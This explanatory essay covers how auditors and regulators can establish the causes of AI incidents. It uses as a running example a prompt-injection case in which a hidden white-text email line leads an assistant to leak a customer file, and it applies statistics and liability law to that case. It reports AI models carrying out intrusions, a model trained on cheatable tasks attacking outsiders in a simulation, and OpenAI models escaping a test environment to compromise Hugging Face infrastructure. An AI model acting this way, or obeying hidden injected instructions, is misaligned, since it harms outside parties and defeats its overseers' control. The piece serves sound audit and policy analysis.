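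The best causal evidence comes from a training experiment. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 saved partway through training and continued training it with more exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task. The bias score fell from an average of 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with some early exercises of this kind but released a version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now calls leaving them out a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. That is plausible, but the released version had also been trained with a penalty for unnecessary questions, and Anthropic's tests at the time found only a small difference between the two versions. The newer experiment, like the clear instruction about shutdown, identifies something that reduces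 the behaviour but doesn't establish its cause.

In a different experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating. In a simulation of another company's security incident, a model trained this way carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs. None of the eight released models in the comparison, including Mythos 5, did so. Training that rewards cheating can therefore lead a model to attack outsiders, but the simulation gives no evidence that this happened in Mythos 5.

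Anthropic concluded that it could not identify a single root cause of the incidents. It calls a configuration error the proximate cause and says the error exposed a second failure, in the models' behaviour. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief and how much weight to give a model's account of its reasoning.

### Outside checks

Almost all of this evidence comes from the company whose models caused the harm. Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can check the company's interpretation of it, but they would need the same model in the same configuration to repeat the edits.

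METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks and an option to extend. The UK institute is also sharing its transcripts with METR. On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it covers a different document and draws only on Anthropic's internal version of that document. By early December, METR did not appear to have published any findings on the intrusions.

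## What can an auditor soundly claim?

Suppose the company behind the email assistant hires an auditor. She has the log, which contains the hidden line, and the company would like her to write that the line caused the leak. That sentence could mean at least five things, some of which need much stronger evidence than others. The easiest mistake is to gather evidence for one claim and report a stronger one.

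### This text was in the prompt

To say this, the auditor needs a record of the prompt as the model received it and some reason to believe that nobody has altered the record. She doesn't need the model. Her report might read:

> When the assistant acted at 14:02, its prompt contained an email from an outside address. The email included a request, in white text, for the customer's file.

A log can show that a line was in the prompt, but not that the line made the assistant send the file. An auditor can draw a stronger conclusion when something is missing from the log. If a complete log doesn't contain a certain email, that email didn't influence the output, unless it left a trace, such as a note in the assistant's memory. Without such a trace, the auditor can clear the email's sender without running the model.

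### This prompt produces the harm at a certain rate

To estimate how often an assistant leaks, an auditor needs to keep the model version, settings and surrounding software the same across runs, and decide in advance what counts as a leak. If the assistant leaks in 30 of 100 runs, a standard formula gives a 95 percent interval of 22 to 40 percent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95 percent of the time. With 300 leaks in 1,000 runs, the interval narrows to 27 to 33 percent.

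> With this prompt, model version and temperature, the assistant sent the file in 30 of 100 runs (95 percent interval: 22 to 40 percent).

The auditor's runs have to be independent. If the service stores a reply and returns it to every identical request, a hundred requests give her only one independent run.

Auditors are most likely to overstate this claim when nothing goes wrong. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ harmless runs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce such a streak 5 percent of the time satisfies

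$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred harmless runs are therefore consistent with a leak rate of up to 3 percent. If the company's assistant handles 10,000 inboxes a day, a 3 percent rate would mean 300 leaks a day. The auditor can soundly claim to have seen no leak in 100 runs, but not that the assistant does not leak.

### Replacing this part changes the rate

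The auditor compares two versions of the prompt that differ only in the hidden line, and she has to state what she put in its place. She should alternate between the versions so that any change in the service during the test affects both equally.

The number of runs depends on how far apart the rates are. To tell a rate $p$ from a rate $q$, with $\bar p$ as their average, each version needs about

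$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)+q(1-q)}\right)^2}{(p-q)^2}$$

runs. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when the versions don't differ, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference when they do. For 30 and 10 percent the answer is 62 runs of each version. Smaller differences cost far more. Telling 30 from 20 percent takes about 290 runs of each version, 30 from 25 percent about 1,250, and 2 from 1 percent about 2,300.

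When we replaced the hidden line with an ordinary sentence and kept everything else the same, the assistant leaked in 6 of 62 runs instead of 19 of 62. We chose this line before running any tests.

The last sentence of that statement matters because an auditor who tests many passages will find some that seem to have an effect by luck. If she tests 40 passages that do nothing, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, she should expect two false alarms, and the chance of at least one is about 87 percent. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent by 40, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to 3.23 and the 62 runs to 131. The total is then about 5,400 runs if the 40 tests share one set of unedited runs. She can use fewer runs by screening all 40 passages roughly, then testing the most suspicious one again with fresh runs. She should report only the fresh figures, since luck probably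 inflated that passage's screening figures.

Auditors commonly overstate a finding by not saying what text replaced the passage, although a different replacement might have given a different leak rate. They make the opposite error when they report that a passage has no effect because the difference was too small to detect. With 62 runs of each version, an auditor will usually fail to detect the effect of a passage that raises the leak rate from 25 to 30 percent.

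Evidence of this kind is rare in published work on agents. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models sort 41 papers that analyse why agents fail. One model found a single paper that restored a run partway through and continued the same agent from there, and the other found three. For any given incident, Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept either a new experiment or an estimate from a method already checked against a representative set of real interventions.

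### This part was necessary, with a probability between two bounds

To judge how likely it is that the actual leak depended on the line, the auditor needs the leak rates with and without the line, and a record that the line was in the prompt when the leak happened. If those rates are exactly 30 and 10 percent, Tian and Pearl's limits put this likelihood, called the probability of necessity, between 0.67 and 1.

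She doesn't know the rates exactly, though. The lower limit is $1 - q/p$, so it depends on the ratio of the two rates. For 19 and 6 leaks in 62 runs, a 95 percent interval for the logarithm of that ratio is

$$\ln\frac{19}{6} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{19}-\frac{1}{62}+\frac{1}{6}-\frac{1}{62}}$$

which puts the ratio itself between 1.4 and 7.4. At the low end, the lower limit on necessity falls to 0.26. So 62 runs are enough to show that the line raises the risk but not that it probably made the difference. For that, the line has to more than double the risk. If the true rates are 30 and 10 percent, an 80 percent chance of demonstrating this takes about 540 runs of each version. With 162 leaks in 540 runs against 54 in 540, she could write:

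> Given that the leak happened, we estimate at least a 56 percent probability, after allowing for sampling error, that replacing the line with an ordinary sentence would have prevented it. Our tests do not rule out a probability as high as 100 percent.

A single figure, such as "There is a 67 percent chance that the line was to blame", is correct only if the line never prevents a leak that would otherwise have happened. An auditor who assumes this should say so.

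### This part was the only cause

This claim is false for the email assistant, which leaked in 10 percent of runs without the hidden line. In those runs, something else in the prompt or the model's own tendencies was enough to cause the leak.

In other cases the claim may hold. The part has to produce the harm alone, the rest of the prompt has to be harmless without it, and added text must never prevent the harm. When outputs are random, no number of runs can strictly establish that the rest is harmless, but 3,000 clean runs limit its rate to about 0.1 percent. A careful report would look something like this:

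> We divided the prompt into 12 passages and found one cause of the leak, the hidden line, for this model and software. The line by itself produced a leak in 58 of 200 runs, and the prompt without it produced none in 3,000 runs. We assume that no other passage suppresses leaks, and our tests gave no sign that any does.

People who overstate their findings have usually deleted one passage, seen the harm stop, and called that passage "the cause". The experiment supports calling it "a cause", since an incident can have several. Anthropic ran far more experiments on its models' intrusions than xAI has published on Grok, but still declined to name a single root cause.

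### When records or access are missing

| What is missing | What the auditor can still claim | What she has to give up |
|---|---|---|
| The log of the prompt | Rates for a prompt she has rebuilt, if she adds "if this was the prompt" | Any unconditional claim about what the model read |
| The exact model version | What the prompt contained, and rates for a named substitute | Rates for the model that did the harm, and bounds on necessity that depend on them |
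| The weights and internal states | In principle, all five claims | Some ways of checking how the output came about |
| Any way to run the model | What the prompt contained | Rates, and everything that depends on them |

A missing log is hard to replace, and the company that runs a product may never have had a complete one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that businesses deploying a model may not be able to monitor everything users put in its context, and that agents' memory systems may not keep enough information for an investigation. The paper also recommends that companies keep organisational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were in place. An auditor needs these records to explain how a bad instruction got into the prompt.

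A missing model version is easier to overlook. Companies update and retire models, and the current version may leak at a different rate from the one that leaked in March. If the auditor can test the versions just before and after the March one, and the hidden line triples the risk in both, it probably does in the March version too. If the results differ, she can't tell how much the line raised the risk in March. Ideally, the provider would run her tests on the original weights.

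An auditor doesn't need the model's weights for most purposes, because she can get rates and bounds from outputs alone. Even when a hosted model doesn't allow exact replay, Pakhomov and Nijkamp suggest she can show that restored runs behave like live ones on a named measure, to within a margin she fixed beforehand. Showing this is enough to support a claim about rates.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

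The law on reporting incidents requires much less than a unique cause. Article 73 of the AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run a power grid. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 73*, requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, where suspicion of a link is enough, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

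The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) uses a but-for test to link a system's malfunction to a harm. The malfunction counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have happened, or probably wouldn't have, had the system worked properly. The link can be indirect, as when a system misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the misreading, and the patient suffers. The test doesn't require anyone to know which part of a prompt led to the malfunction, so a provider may have to report before an auditor has run any tests.

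A but-for test still fails when either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. Suppose a hospital uses two AI tools, both wrongly rate a patient as low-risk, and either rating alone would have led the doctor to send her home. Without one of the ratings, the doctor would still have sent her home, so neither tool counts as a cause. The phrase "in its concrete form" helps only if some detail of the harm would have been different. Otherwise, the test taken literally would leave neither provider with a duty to report, which can't be what the Commission intends.

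Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate after reporting an incident, and to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later assessment of the causes. The Commission's draft lists software updates, configuration changes and modified log files among the alterations to consider. xAI responded to Grok's posts by removing the old code and restructuring the whole system. A provider of a high-risk system would have to tell the authorities before making that kind of change.

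For now, this duty applies to few systems. The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) left Article 73 unchanged but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. An ordinary email assistant probably won't be high-risk even then. The guidance was due by 2 August 2025, but Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists it as a draft after the postponement.

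The amended act gives some investigators better access. When the same company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, incident reports for high-risk systems generally go to the EU's AI Office. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the office may order such companies to provide access to their systems and to keep whatever data it considers necessary, though an order to keep data helps most if it comes before the logs expire.

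### General-purpose models

Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies somewhat less reluctant to write down a probable cause.

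The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for these companies to show that they comply. Its final version, from July 2025, kept the third draft's request for a root cause analysis, which should describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs. Because "factors" is plural, a company can satisfy this wording by reporting several tested contributions. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents* dates the form for these reports to 4 November 2025. The code doesn't prescribe how many runs, which controls or what kind of replacement text an analysis needs, so a company could fill in the form with a list of untested suspicions.

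Regulators have begun to use these powers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). A company could answer these questions without establishing what caused any of the incidents.

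### California and New York

California's SB 53, a law on the largest AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm and use causal words: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that "results in" death or injury, harm "resulting from" a catastrophic risk, and loss of control "causing" death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This kind requires no injury, so nobody has to trace an injury to its cause.

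The California statute requires the report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally, but it doesn't require a root cause.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition. An earlier version had set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for reports. A leaked customer file would not normally meet the definition in either state.

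Insurers may ask harder questions than regulators do. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim.

### When a court presumes the cause

When the evidence in a lawsuit is inconclusive, the rules on proof decide who loses. The EU's new product liability rules shift some of the risk of losing to manufacturers. They treat software as a product and, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

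An injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes this easier in several ways:

- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
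- The court presumes the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with the defect.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the defect or the causal link is likely, as EUbusiness also explains.

One example of such complexity in the directive's preamble is a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, so it has a reason to keep its logs and old model versions, which it may need to show that its product was not the cause.

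A legal presumption of causation decides who wins a case when the cause is uncertain, but it isn't evidence of the cause. An auditor shouldn't write that a defect caused an injury just because a court would presume it did. She can report, for example, that harmful outputs were three times as frequent with the suspected text in the prompt as without it, and leave lawyers to argue whether that makes a causal link likely.

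Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability also doesn't shrink because a third party's act contributed to the damage. If a chatbot is defective because it obeys hidden instructions in documents, and someone is injured as a result, the company can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the stranger who wrote the instruction. The directive probably wouldn't help the customer whose file leaked, because it covers injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data, but not a loss of privacy alone.

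### When several causes were each enough

Overdetermination is an old problem in law. In the standard example, two people start separate fires, which merge and destroy a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Under a strict but-for test, neither person is liable, so the owner gets nothing, even though he would have been compensated if only one of them had started a fire.

In 1920, Minnesota's supreme court rejected that result in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway*. It let the jury decide whether the railway's fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. Other American courts adopted this idea as the "substantial factor" test. The test gives the right result for the two fires, but it leaves open how large a factor has to be to count as substantial. The American Law Institute publishes influential summaries of US law called Restatements.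 Its third Restatement of tort law drops the phrase from its account of factual cause and instead treats each of several acts as a cause if each alone would have caused the harm at the same time.

Legal scholars have a more exact version, the NESS test, which Richard Wright developed in 1985 from an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. In the poison prompt, the role-play (A) and the request (B) are each necessary to the set {A, B}, and the hidden instruction (C) is necessary to the set {C}. All three count as causes under this test, although none is a but-for cause.

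If added text never prevents the harm, a but-for cause belongs to every minimal sufficient set, while a NESS cause only has to belong to at least one. A court that uses the NESS test can hold whoever wrote the hidden instruction liable even though the role-play and the request would have produced the recipe anyway. That person can't avoid liability by showing that the prompt had no unique cause.

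Wright doesn't count a factor as a cause if something else cut off its effect. If the chatbot, following the hidden instruction, put the recipe in a note before the role-play could produce it, only the hidden instruction counts as a cause.

Sometimes only one suspect caused the harm and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. California's supreme court required each hunter to prove that the pellet wasn't his, and since neither could, both were liable. Similarly, two attackers might send the email assistant the same hidden line. If only one of their emails reached the prompt and the company has lost the log, running the model again wouldn't show whose it was. A court could still decide who should be liable despite the uncertainty, but the auditor should still report that she doesn't know whose email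 the assistant read.

### Do looser tests blame too many people?

The NESS test can count many things as causes. If any ten of a prompt's 20 sample conversations are just enough to produce a harmful output, each of the 20 is a necessary element of some sufficient set. If a different person wrote each conversation, all 20 people would count as causes of the harm. Where the law lets a victim collect the full amount from any liable party, the richest could have to pay for the whole harm despite contributing very little to it.

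The US Supreme Court took a similar worry seriously in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). A man had died after taking several drugs, including heroin that Burrage had sold him, and experts couldn't say that he would have lived without the heroin. Burrage faced a longer sentence under a law that applies when death "results from" the drug. Prosecutors argued that the heroin only had to contribute to the death. The court held that the phrase normally requires a but-for cause, and objected that a "contributing" cause has no clear lower limit. It left open how to treat a drug that would have killed by itself. Vagueness is a more serious problem in a criminal case like this one than in a civil suit or a reporting law, but SB 53 uses very similar words and may face the same argument.

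The usual reply is that being a cause isn't enough for liability. The employee's request that the assistant clear her inbox may have been necessary to the leak, but she did nothing wrong. A court also has to find a defect or careless conduct, and the harm has to be of the kind that made the conduct careless. The third Restatement excludes trivial contributions to a larger set of causes, and the Commission's draft guidance excludes incidents due to users' wrong and unexpected use of a system.

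These limits answer most of the worry, though they rely on judgments about conduct that experiments can't settle. They also work badly if the court can't tell a trivial contribution from a large one. A report that lists the hidden line, the company's instruction and the employee's request as "contributing factors" makes them look equally important. If the report adds that replacing the hidden line lowers the leak rate from 30 to 10 percent, while rewording the employee's request lowers it only to 29 percent, the court can see which of the two is worth arguing about.
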